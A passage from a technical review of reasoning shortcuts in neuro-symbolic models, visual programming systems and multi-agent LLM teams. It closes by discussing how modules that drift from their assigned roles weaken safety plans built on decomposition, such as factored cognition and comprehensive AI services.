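The matrix method writes the rules as a matrix with one entry for each possible pair of readings, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". When readings break a rule, the method sends the error directly back to them. NeurASP also lists the possible readings explicitly, but uses a separate logic solver to work out how to correct the network.

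The 41.1% figure is almost exactly what a shortcut would produce. A reader that fits the original four sums must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it can read 2 as any of three values. If it picks a wrong one, it also misreads every 3 and 4. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images of these five digits, so both systems must have learned a shortcut in nearly every run.

Adding the sum 0+2=2 forces the digit reader to read 2 correctly, and the other sums then determine 3 and 4. Takemura and colleagues trace some shortcuts to groups of concepts that no rule connects. This result fits their analysis because the new sum connects 0 and 1 with 2, 3 and 4.

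No shortcut that reads each digit consistently remains after this addition, so the low scores further down the table must have another cause. The paper suggests that systems such as DeepProbLog struggle to escape their initial shortcuts, but DeepProbLog's score of 0.2% probably reflects a training or implementation problem. A score that low means it misread even the zeros, although 0+0=0 allows only one reading. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024), DeepProbLog read about 43% of the digits correctly on the original task and got at least 90% of the answers right.

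Takemura and Inoue also compared five formulas for "and" on ordinary digit addition. Multiplying the two truth values gave 91.7% digit accuracy, while taking their minimum gave 82.9%, the lowest of the five. The minimum sends a correction only to the smaller value. This could be a drawback for module networks that use the minimum as their fixed `and`, although they apply it to attention maps rather than digits.

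#### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

Takemura and Inoue call shortcuts such as those in MNIST-Half "cognition shortcuts". They distinguish these from "constraint satisfaction shortcuts", in which the system satisfies a rule by making sure the rule never applies.

One example is a digit classifier trained without any labelled 6s but given the rule "if the image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". The network can satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, or by no longer classifying upside-down images as 9s.

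Semantic Loss never read an upside-down 6 as a 9, but it recognised none of the 6s. DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised none. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them and DeepStochLog 97.7%. On a different set of handwritten digits, these two scores fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

NeurASP did very well with the added sums but failed completely here, so a method that resists one kind of shortcut may not resist the other. The experiments used only digits, and the paper leaves open whether the matrix method would work on photographs.

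### Prototypes from one example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy uses a few labelled examples as fixed points of reference. A network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows concept c depends on its distance d_c from that concept's prototype:

p(c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²).

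If an image has squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 from the prototypes for dog, cat and shark, its probabilities of belonging to those classes are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. During training, the network learns to place labelled images near the right prototypes and to follow the rules on all the other images.

Prototypes also change how the network learns from the unlabelled images. When an ordinary network breaks a rule, the correction depends only on the rule, but with prototypes it also depends on which concepts the image already resembles. In the paper's example, the rules are that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. For a picture of a dog, an ordinary network receives corrections of about 1.0 for all four animals. With prototypes, the corrections are about 2.0 for dog, 0.3 for cat, 0.25 for duck and 0.0005 for shark. A rule that fits several animals is therefore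 much less likely to make the network classify the dog as a shark.

With one labelled image per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 0.25 to 0.94 on Kand-Logic. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested how much of this gain came from the labels alone by pretraining an ordinary network on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies. That network reached 0.55 on MNIST-EvenOdd and 0.91 on Kand-Logic, so on Kand-Logic the labelled images account for nearly all of the improvement and prototypes add little.

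The method works this well only when every concept has its own labeled example. DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one Kand-Logic concept had no label, and to 0.42 when two had none.

#### The clustering assumption

The theoretical guarantee assumes that all images of a concept are closest to the same prototype, even if that prototype has the wrong name. Under this assumption, one labelled image per concept excludes as many shortcuts as labelling every image of that concept. If all the pedestrians are closest to one prototype, a single labelled pedestrian is enough to give that prototype the right name.

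Handwritten digits and simple shapes form such groups fairly easily, but street scenes may not. A pedestrian can be a distant figure at night or a child half hidden by a car, and the same image may also contain a red light.

The results on BDD-OIA are weak. Labelling all 21 concepts in 126 images, less than 1% of the training set, raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16, but the standard deviation was 0.15, so the gain could be due to chance. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, which means the network used more of the concepts, though it still mostly assigned them wrongly.

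Even the baseline score is uncertain. The BEARS paper reports a concept F1 of 0.34 for plain DeepProbLog on the same dataset, twice the score that Andolfi and Giunchiglia reached with prototypes. The two studies must have trained or scored the model differently, so only comparisons within each study are very informative.

#### A less stable replication

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, retrained the version that combines prototypes with Semantic Loss. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported a concept F1 of 0.98 for it on MNIST-EvenOdd, with almost no variation. The ten new runs averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.20, because some of them still learned shortcuts. A single labelled example per concept therefore does not guarantee in practice that a model will avoid shortcuts.

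The paper's own method, Soft-PNet, first lists concept vectors that satisfy the rules. For each training example, it weights the listed vectors by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards their weighted average. Designers therefore no longer have to turn each new set of rules into a smooth training loss.

Soft-PNet raised the average to 0.96 on MNIST-EvenOdd, with a standard deviation of 0.08. On Kand-Logic and a small Sudoku task, it did about as well as the earlier prototype method and trained faster. An older method that searches for valid concept vectors without prototypes judged 76% of the Sudoku boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly.

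In Galván-López and colleagues' own Sudoku test, Soft-PNet still read 90% of the digits correctly without the labelled examples, but 73% when it kept only one candidate vector per training example instead of several. This suggests that keeping several candidates matters more than the labelled examples, which the researchers describe as the most important part of the method. They have not yet tested it on BDD-OIA.

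### Models that know their concepts are ambiguous

If the data fit more than one meaning of a concept, a model can at least assign low confidence to its predictions of that concept, but ordinary predictors rarely do. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights usually does so with high confidence, so its confidence scores don't reveal the error.

The BEARS method trains several concept extractors to give the right answers but differ in the concepts they assign, then averages their outputs. One extractor might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian", so for either object the average is split evenly between the two labels. Both extractors recognise green lights correctly, so the average stays confident about those.

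The method trains the extractors one after another. Extractor number t maximises

log-likelihood of the answers + γ₁ · KL(pₜ ‖ p̄) + γ₂ · H(pₜ),

where pₜ is its distribution over concepts and p̄ is the average over the extractors so far, including itself. The KL term rewards it for differing from the others. The entropy H rewards it for being less certain, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the two rewards.

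Marconato and colleagues tested this using calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 99% sure of its concepts and right 30% of the time has a gap of 69 percentage points. On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept calibration error from 69% to 37%, while an ordinary ensemble reduced it to 64%. On pairs of digits missing from training, BEARS reduced the error from 87% to 38%. On pairs seen in training, the calibration error for the answers rose from 2% to 9%.

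BEARS also reduced the concept calibration error on the real driving images from 84% to 58%. For the group of concepts that determine whether to stop or go forward, the error fell from 75% to 14%. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, but five to ten were enough in these experiments.

#### Where to spend labels

Better uncertainty estimates also reduce the number of concept labels a model needs. On a version of Kand-Logic, the researchers started with ten labelled red squares, then added labels for the objects the model was least certain about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 additional labels. An ordinary DeepProbLog model levelled off at about 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects. It was confident in its wrong concepts, so its uncertainty estimates were no use for choosing which objects to label.

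A concept can have low uncertainty and still be wrong, because all the extractors may have learned the same wrong meaning, especially if there are only a few of them.

#### Why a single ordinary network falls short

Most concept extractors predict each concept independently, which prevents them from representing some kinds of uncertainty. The overview gives the example of computing the XOR of two bits from images that show 1 and 0, where the answer is 1. A network that can't distinguish which image shows which bit should assign a probability of one half to (1, 0) and one half to (0, 1), but independent predictions can't represent that distribution.

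A network that predicts the two bits independently can only represent an even split between the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) by making each bit 1 with probability one half. This gives a quarter of the probability to each of the four combinations, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong answer. Training on answers will therefore push the network towards confidence in one of the two readings. An ensemble avoids the problem because its members can learn different readings.

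NeSyDM, a more recent method, needs only one model. It starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. In the XOR example, it could pick the first bit at random and choose the second to match the answer. According to the overview, NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Concepts from pretrained models

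Pretrained vision-language models have already learned from captions what dogs and red lights look like, which might seem to make these remedies unnecessary. Bortolotti and colleagues included one such model, CLIP, in their 2024 tests. They trained a network to give the answers from CLIP's image features, then used a separate technique to identify which concepts the network had represented.

On Kand-Logic, the CLIP network scored 0.99 for answers and 0.32 for concepts, almost the same concept score as an ordinary network without CLIP (0.33). On the rendered driving scenes, it scored 0.90 for answers and 0.43 for concepts. It handled the emergency rules best, with a drop of only 9 points in its answer score, so the pretrained features seem to have helped despite not showing up in the concept scores.

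These results are weak evidence about CLIP's own concepts, because the technique for extracting concepts adds noise that may have lowered the scores, and the test never required CLIP to name a shape or colour. The test does show that good features do not ensure that a network trained on answers will organise them into the intended concepts.

A designer could instead use a vision-language model to label the concepts, which would make concept supervision, the most reliable remedy, much cheaper. The overview warns that such labels can be noisy and describes a related problem, symbol hallucination. In work by Stein and colleagues (2025), language models that had to produce both the concepts and a program for a task sometimes invented poorly grounded symbols and still reached high accuracy. The August 2026 version of the overview still treats whether pretrained models themselves learn reasoning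 shortcuts as an open question.

Whether a pretrained model keeps its assigned role probably depends largely on whether training continues. If the model stays fixed, rewards for correct answers cannot change what it detects as a "dog". It may still miss a dog because of limited ability, but its concept has not drifted. If training on answers adjusts the model, or a later module that can compensate for its mistakes, that training can again reward drift.

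## Programs that call pretrained models

In visual programming, a language model writes a short program that calls existing vision models, so no modules need training. *Visual Programming* (2022) introduced VisProg, and ViperGPT followed in 2023.

The vision models usually stay frozen, meaning they get no further training, so they can't drift from their assigned roles. But the names in the program can still mislead a reader about what the models do, and some later work trains the called models again.

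### How a visual program runs

ViperGPT gives a language model the question and a description of the functions it may use. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) shows the Python program for "How many black cats are in the image?". The program calls `find('cat')`, keeps the results that pass `verify_property('cat', 'black')`, and returns the length of the resulting list.

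This is almost the same program an NMN would run, but the parts are different. `find` calls an object detector, `verify_property` calls a model that measures how well an image matches text, and ordinary Python does the counting. Another function, `simple_query`, sends a question about some part of the image to BLIP-2, a general vision-language model.

The design removes the main information leak in the system of Subramanian and colleagues. The detector receives only the word "cat", so the program's later query about black cats cannot affect its output.

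### What can go wrong without training

The called models make obvious mistakes. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question was "Are there any fruits or toilets?" The image contained neither, but the detector drew a box for "fruit".

A function's name can also misdescribe what the model behind it does. `verify_property` sounds like it checks a property of the cat, but the underlying model only compares a cropped picture with some text. A crop of a tabby on a black sofa might match "black cat" fairly well. The function has always worked this way, so it hasn't drifted from its role, but someone reading the program is misled just as much as if it had.

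A program can also pass the whole question to one general model. Wan and colleagues give their language model example programs to imitate. One answers "Who is on the plastic chair?" by sending that exact question, with the full image, to a question-answering model. Another turns the statement "One dog is laying down" into the question "How many dogs are laying down?" and asks it of each photograph. A single call then does the work that an NMN would divide among `find`, `filter` and `count`. The call performs its stated role, but the program shows very little about how the system got its answer, as with the `extract-answer` module in the text system. Some systems also keep a general model as a fallback. *PropTest* (2024) tests each program's output and can redirect the question to such a model when a test fails.

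#### How much work the general model does

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much ViperGPT depends on BLIP-2. They first gave ViperGPT the full set of functions for every benchmark, whereas the original system used a different selection for each. On average across two benchmarks, ViperGPT went from 8.7 percentage points ahead of BLIP-2 to 0.8 points behind. In separate tests, they then removed either BLIP-2 or everything except BLIP-2. The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks, as judged by a language model.

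| Version | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 asked directly | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 (better of two prompts) | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 |

ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance when BLIP-2 was its only vision function. It did better on two multiple-choice tests than it did with the full set of functions. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 accounts for most of ViperGPT's performance.

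The third row seems to contradict this, because ViperGPT also kept 84% of its performance without BLIP-2. The researchers take this as a sign that the other functions can compensate, which would mean that the roles overlap and that a program's call to a function doesn't show the function was needed. But the 84% figure depends heavily on the judge. Under OK-VQA's own scoring rule, removing BLIP-2 lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 7.7%. That rule is too strict about wording, but the judge may be too generous, and some of the answers it accepted probably came from a language model's general knowledge instead of the image.

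### Two error counts that disagree

If a visual program gives a wrong answer, either the program or one of the models it called was wrong. Two studies sorted errors this way and reached opposite conclusions. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes 58% of errors to the programs. Wan and colleagues find very few wrong programs and attribute most errors to the vision models.

| | Wu and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
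|---|---|---|
| System | ViperGPT | VisProg |
| Program writer | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Program language | Python with a library of functions | A short list of fixed modules |
| Examples inspected | 100 each from GQA, NLVR2 and RefCOCOg | 100 each from GQA, NLVR2 and Open Images |
| Main source of error | Programs (49% to 62% by dataset) | Vision models |

Differences in the language model that writes the programs probably explain a good part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama models that Wu and colleagues mainly used. When they switched from the 7-billion version to one ten times larger, without changing the vision models, accuracy on NLVR2 rose from 59.7% to 68.1%. VisProg's original 2022 analysis, which used an older language model, also supports this explanation, since wrong programs were the leading source of error on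 GQA and affected 16% of the examples.

The program language also affects which mistakes count as program errors. For NLVR2, the programs of Wan and colleagues contain only questions to a vision model and simple logic that combines the answers, which leaves few ways to write a wrong program. If one of those questions contains the hard part of a statement, any mistake on it counts as a vision error. In ViperGPT, some of the same reasoning would be in the Python code, where a mistake counts as a program error. Moving work from the program to a general model therefore reduces the number of errors attributed to the program, whether or not the system improves.

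There is also reason to doubt that the vision models cause as many of the errors as Wan and colleagues think. When they replaced the detector and the question-answering model with newer ones, accuracy on GQA before any training was 56.2%, compared with 56.3% for the older pair. If vision were the bottleneck, better vision models should have raised accuracy, although the small size of the new question-answering model may explain why they didn't. Many of the errors may instead be about wording, since GQA accepts only exact matches. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, BLIP-2 scored 41.9% on GQA by exact match but 51.1% with the language-model judge.

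#### Right answers from wrong programs

Both counts leave out the cases that matter most for faithfulness, where a wrong program gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues needed correct programs as training data and treated a program as correct if its answer was correct. When they checked 100 of these programs from each dataset by hand, they found that 16% were wrong for GQA, 13% for the counting dataset TallyQA, 19% for RefCOCO (where the system must locate an object) and 40% for NLVR2.

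NLVR2 is so much worse because its answers are only true or false. A rough calculation shows that the figures are consistent. About 25,100 of the 44,500 NLVR2 programs gave the right answer, and 40% of those, or about 10,000, were wrong programs that got it by luck. If a wrong program gives the right answer half the time, about 10,000 more wrong programs should be among the 19,400 that failed. That is about half of the failures, which agrees with the 49% to 62% from the direct count.

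The lucky programs were also used to train VDebugger, the tool the paper describes. It has a critic, which reads a record of every executed line and marks the faulty part, and a refiner, which rewrites that part. In one example, the critic caught a program that had correctly listed two different jacket colours but then returned "yes" to the question of whether the skiers' jackets matched. VDebugger raised accuracy by up to 3.2 points for programs by the two smaller CodeLlama models, but on NLVR2, two in five of the examples labelled correct in the critic's training data were wrong.

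Freezing the vision models doesn't entirely remove the incentive problem, because selecting or training programs by their final answers still rewards wrong programs that happen to reach the correct answer.

### Training the called models on final answers

Wan and colleagues go further and train the vision models themselves, with only the final answers as supervision. NMN modules drifted from their assigned roles under the same conditions.

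A normal VisProg program can't be trained this way because each step passes on only its top choice. If the question-answering model gives "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, the next step receives just "no", and a small change in the model makes no difference to the result. Their method, EVPG, keeps all the probabilities. Suppose the program locates a laptop, crops the picture to it and asks whether it is plastic. The probability of an answer a is then

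P(a) = Σₖ P(box k | "laptop") · P(a | crop k, "Is the laptop made of plastic?"),

which adds up the answer's probability over every box that the detector might have chosen. Fixed formulas combine the sub-answers. For "and", the method multiplies the two probabilities of being true, and for "or" it takes 1 minus the product of the two probabilities of being false. Every step is now smooth, so the error in the final answer can flow back into the detector and the question-answering model, just as it does in an NMN.

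One of their NLVR2 examples is a statement about a laptop standing like a tent, with an image on its inverted screen. The program checks each of the two photographs for a laptop standing that way and for such an image, then combines the four answers.

| Probability of "yes" | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tent-like laptop, left photograph | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Tent-like laptop, right photograph | 0.07 | 0.05 |
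| Image on screen, left photograph | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Image on screen, right photograph | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Whole statement true | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The statement is true, so training fixed the answer. The original mistake seems to have been in the first row, which changed the most.

But consider what the final answer alone would teach the model here. Write a, b, c and d for the four probabilities, from top to bottom. The bottom row is

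[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] · [1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)],

which goes up if *any* of the four goes up. At the starting values, raising b helps about two thirds as much as raising a, even if the laptop on the right is lying flat. This is the problem of the brown sofa again. In this case b went down slightly, so other training examples must have kept it in check.

The design makes severe drift less likely than in an NMN. The models can already recognize laptops before this training, which adjusts only a small part of the question-answering model. That model also receives only its own question and picture, so it can't use the rest of the statement to work out what answer the program needs. But the same model answers every kind of sub-question, so a tendency to answer "yes" too often would affect all of them.

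#### Gains in final answers

With BLIP as the question-answering model, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA, from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2 and from 44.9% to 64.9% on Open Images. With a newer model, InternVL1.5-2B, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on GQA and 2.3 points on NLVR2, but from 40.6% to 85.1% on Open Images.

The order of the training programs mattered. Wan and colleagues began with programs that call a vision model once and worked up to programs with four calls. Without this ordering, the gains with BLIP were 2.3 points on GQA and 5.7 on NLVR2.

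An earlier method instead uses a stronger network as a teacher to supervise the intermediate steps. It gained 1.8 points on GQA and 6.9 on NLVR2, slightly less than EVPG, though it started from a slightly different version of BLIP. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's mistakes. They may be right, but a method that can change the intermediate answers in any useful way should also be expected to produce better final answers.

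#### Did the intermediate answers improve?

The paper doesn't establish this. It shows intermediate outputs for only a few examples, such as the laptop one, where the sub-answers mostly moved in a sensible direction.

Its error analysis mostly measures the rise in accuracy again, so it isn't stronger evidence. After training, errors due to vision models fell by 6 points on GQA, 7 on NLVR2 and 24 on Open Images, while accuracy rose by 6, 7 and 26. The analysis assigns a cause only to wrong final answers, so an example leaves the error count if a bad sub-answer now leads to a right final answer.

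The 44.5-point gain on Open Images is the most suspicious result. In one example, the question is what the person holding a microphone is doing. The model answered "talking" before training and "sitting" afterwards, and the dataset's answer is "sitting". Someone with a microphone could easily be doing both. Training may have taught the model which kind of answer counts as correct in the dataset, which would also explain how such a large gain was possible.

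A transfer test offers some evidence of real improvement. Training on GQA alone raised the system's accuracy on Open Images from 40.6% to 44.7%. When the researchers trained the same model on GQA without programs and then put it into VisProg, it reached 43.5%. Training through the program seems to have taught the model something about sub-questions that carries over, but the gain over training without programs is only 1.2 points.

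Wan and colleagues also deliberately damaged some of the training programs by swapping modules or replacing their inputs. With half of the programs damaged, training still raised accuracy by 2.6 points on GQA and 4.2 on NLVR2. They present this as robustness, and the undamaged half may well explain the gains. But each damaged program rewards a model for answering the wrong question in whatever way makes the program's final output correct, and final accuracy barely shows whether the model learned to do this.

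GQA includes object labels, so it would be fairly easy to score the detector's boxes before and after training. That test would show whether the detector, at least, stays faithful to its assigned role.

### Checking each step

#### Labels from running the program

*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses visual programs to grade reasoning steps automatically. Its method, SVIP, has a language model write a program block by block, runs the program, and gives each block three labels. It then turns the blocks into written reasoning steps that keep those labels, and trains a reward model to predict the labels.

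The three labels are narrower than they sound. "Relevance" means the code ran without an error. "Logic" means the code passed tests of data formats and of operations such as "and" and "or". "Attribute" means other models' outputs agreed with what the called vision model returned. Of the three, "Attribute" is the closest to module-wise faithfulness.

The program `exist(filter[black](find[dogs]))` is wrong for "All the dogs are black" because it checks whether any dog is black. It still runs and returns a yes or no, and other models would agree about which boxes contain black dogs, so it could get full marks on all three labels. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement with a person, because the models may share a mistake.

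Gao and colleagues report that the labels were 83% similar to manual ones. On a test set of 5,509 steps, GPT-4o matched the relevance labels 82% of the time but the attribute labels only 57%. The best reward model trained with SVIP reached 92% and 59%. For a yes-or-no label, 59% is not much better than guessing, so automatic graders of this kind are weakest at judging whether a step correctly describes the picture.

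#### Faithful steps and right answers come apart

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, studied vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some of the reasoning steps describe the image, although nobody assigns them that role. The researchers used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to pick out these descriptive steps and judge whether each one was true. The results below show the share of descriptive steps judged false for four models on MMVP, a test of 300 questions about visual details.

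| Model | False descriptive steps | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |

Of the four models, the most accurate made the most false statements about the images, and the least accurate made the fewest. Four models are too few to show that accuracy and faithfulness are opposed, but accuracy was a poor measure of faithfulness here.

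They also tried repairing the reasoning. A detector flags the first false step, the model rewrites it, and the reasoning continues from there. For OpenVLThinker, this cut false steps from 11.8% to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. That drop is only nine questions, so it may be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 6.6 points for the other three models.

The judge's scores for false steps correlated at 0.69 with human annotators' scores, which is acceptable but not great. The detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is closely related to the judge, so some of the improvement may come from the two models using similar criteria for what counts as false.

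#### Programs that can't see the picture

In *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026), a vision-language model writes down the facts that matter in a visual puzzle, such as the walls, entrance and exit of a maze, as a structured list that the paper calls the state. The model also writes a program to solve the puzzle. The program receives only the state, never the image, so if the state puts a wall in the wrong place, the program cannot correct the error.

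They tested the parts separately with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four sets of puzzles. "Inspection" means tools for cropping and measuring the image.

| Version | AlgoPuzzleVQA | VisualPuzzles | VisuLogic | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 82.3% | 61.6% | 35.5% | 85.2% |
| Inspection only | 92.1% | 72.0% | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| Running code only | 90.0% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 89.5% |
| Both | 96.9% | 73.5% | 43.1% | 91.7% |
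| Both, with an explicit state | 97.8% | 75.0% | 49.1% | 93.3% |

The explicit state raised accuracy on every benchmark, by about one to six points, but the full system wrote 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text as the version without a state. The gains suggest that a restricted interface can help accuracy, although in the NMN experiments the narrow `count` modules were less accurate than the one that had access to the image features.

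Jin and colleagues also tested whether the programs use the state. They took 400 puzzles that the saved programs had solved, changed the state so that a different answer became correct, and reran the programs. The programs gave the correct new answer for 98% of the changed puzzles from AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% of those from PuzzleVQA. In 9 of the 17 failures, the program computed the right value but matched it to the wrong answer option or to none. The test resembles the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, and it rules out programs with hard-coded answers.

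The test can't show whether the state matched the picture. It also covers only the program, while the model submits the final answer itself and may do so without running any code. In one colour puzzle, the model worked out the answer from the measurements alone.

The paper sorts the 1,709 questions that the model got wrong without tools by type of error. Misreading the image was the largest group on three of the four benchmarks, at 44% to 55% of errors. The full system corrected 76% of the errors in search and calculation, 55% of those in perception, and 51% of those in working out the rules or representing the problem. An explicit program thus helps most with the part that a computer can do exactly. These categories come mainly from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's judgments of its own mistakes. The paper has no such breakdown for the errors that the full system still makes, so the share of the system's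 states that are wrong is unknown.

### Language models with job titles

Some systems divide a task among several language-model agents and give each one a role, such as planning the work or checking it. Usually the role is just an instruction in the agent's prompt. Unlike an object detector, which can only draw boxes, an agent told to check code can also rewrite it. Because nothing in the design prevents this, agents can leave their roles in the middle of a task without any training.

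Cemri and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known study of how such systems fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives one breakdown:

- About 42% of the failures came from the specification and design of the system, such as ambiguous roles or no rule for when to stop.
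- About 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions.
- The rest came from poor checking of the result or from stopping too early.

The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The percentages are shares of the failures, not of all runs, and the 42% covers much more than agents abandoning their roles. An agent with an ambiguous role may be doing exactly what its instructions say. The percentages also depend on giving each failure one main cause, whereas *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because the causes often interact.

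Clearer instructions don't seem to be enough to keep agents in their roles. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the study, with five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which ignoring the role specification was one of the 14 kinds of failure. The researchers refined the role definitions and how the agents were organised, but these changes alone didn't solve the problem. They also expect that better base models won't remove all of these failures.

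It is often unclear how much the division of labour contributes, as with ViperGPT and BLIP-2. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that single agents with the same tools and information often match or beat teams at a much lower cost. If one agent can do the whole job, training a team only on its final result would bring back the conditions for collapse, because an agent would lose no reward by doing nothing if another agent already did its work.

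## What the evidence means for safety plans built on decomposition

Several proposals for safer AI depend on dividing a system into parts with known jobs. They concern far larger systems than a network that counts dogs, but they also need each part to keep doing the job people think it does.

### What the proposals assume about the parts

The research organisation Ought (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes, where every part of a system is adjusted according to how well the whole performs, from supervising process, where each part is judged by whether it does the right piece of work. For example, a system supervised by process could investigate whether iron supplements would help someone by collecting studies, checking each one for relevance, design and risk of bias, discarding those that fail, and summarising the rest. People would trust the answer because they trust the steps used to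 reach it.

Ought's safety plan requires what it calls factored cognition, which means breaking a long task into short sub-tasks that each make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate them and give feedback. Ought hopes this will make AI useful for questions such as the effects of a policy over decades, where nobody can wait for the outcome. It should also remove the incentive to game the trainers' measure of the outcome. The plan's explicit premise is that people understand the role of each component and have good reasons to think that the component fulfils it.

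Ought also expected something much like role drift. Designers who start with meaningful parts can almost always raise the overall score by training them together, but this "messes with the meaning of the components". Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing system with a "dynamics" network that looks like a model of how the game works. Training rewards MuZero's three networks only for being useful in combination, so the dynamics network need not represent the game in a way anyone could interpret.

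*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that together can do whatever a single general agent could. Developers could identify the components, test them separately and reuse the reliable ones. Reuse could also make a system safer. For example, a model of human behaviour trained on data from playgrounds as well as roads would predict that a child may chase a ball into the street, which a model trained only on data from roads might not.

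Drexler accepts that the inside of a component may stay opaque. His plan only requires that the component's function be identifiable from outside. He acknowledges that training a whole system end to end could prevent that identification, but he expects broad systems to consist of separate competencies anyway, because these are easier to train well and work in more situations.

The module experiments bear on two of his more specific arguments. He points out that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. The experiment that hid the word "black" from `find[dogs]` used this principle, and faithfulness scores rose. He also argues that, under the right optimisation pressures, a system with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability itself. The Layer-count system of Subramanian and colleagues suggests that access alone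 may not be enough, since its `count` module apparently did much of the finding itself although `find` was available.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quantitative safety guarantee instead of a record of passed tests. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system doesn't have to be interpretable.

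However, a safety plan's specification can itself include learned parts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete account of what humans want). At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which some terms are uninterpreted neural networks that connect human concepts to physical states. They cite the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner as a source for this idea. A level 4 specification therefore needs each network to detect the concept it stands for, which training on answers does not guarantee.

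### Reading the steps and reusing the parts

A module that takes on the wrong role can undermine some benefits of a modular design and leave others intact. Marconato and colleagues make this point about neuro-symbolic predictors in their 2026 overview, using the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light.

Suppose the car's extractor reports "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never reports "pedestrian". The developers then reuse it in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way.

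| What is on the road | What the extractor reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Goes | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | **Goes** | **Stop** |
| Both | Red light | Stops | **Goes** | **Stop** |

The car does the right thing in every row, but its explanation is wrong in the third, where it stops for a pedestrian and the stated reason is a red light. Someone reading the explanations without the pictures would have no grounds to object to any of them.

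The ambulance uses the same extractor and drives at pedestrians. Perfect accuracy in the car gave no warning of this.

The ambulance is dangerous because the extractor never reports a pedestrian. If it reported both a red light and a pedestrian whenever it saw a person, "red light" would still be wrong, but the ambulance would stop. How much a wrong role matters therefore depends on the rules that later users write, which the original developers may not know in advance.

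Further training can make the extractor confuse more concepts. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, developers add stop signs to the task, along with a rule that the car must stop for them. The extractor may then also learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

This is a problem for Drexler's plan, which gets much of its reliability from reusing components. Testing components separately would help only if the testers compare the extractor's reports with labelled pictures. If they only check whether the car stops when it should, they will pass the extractor even if its reports are wrong.

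### Constraints on the output

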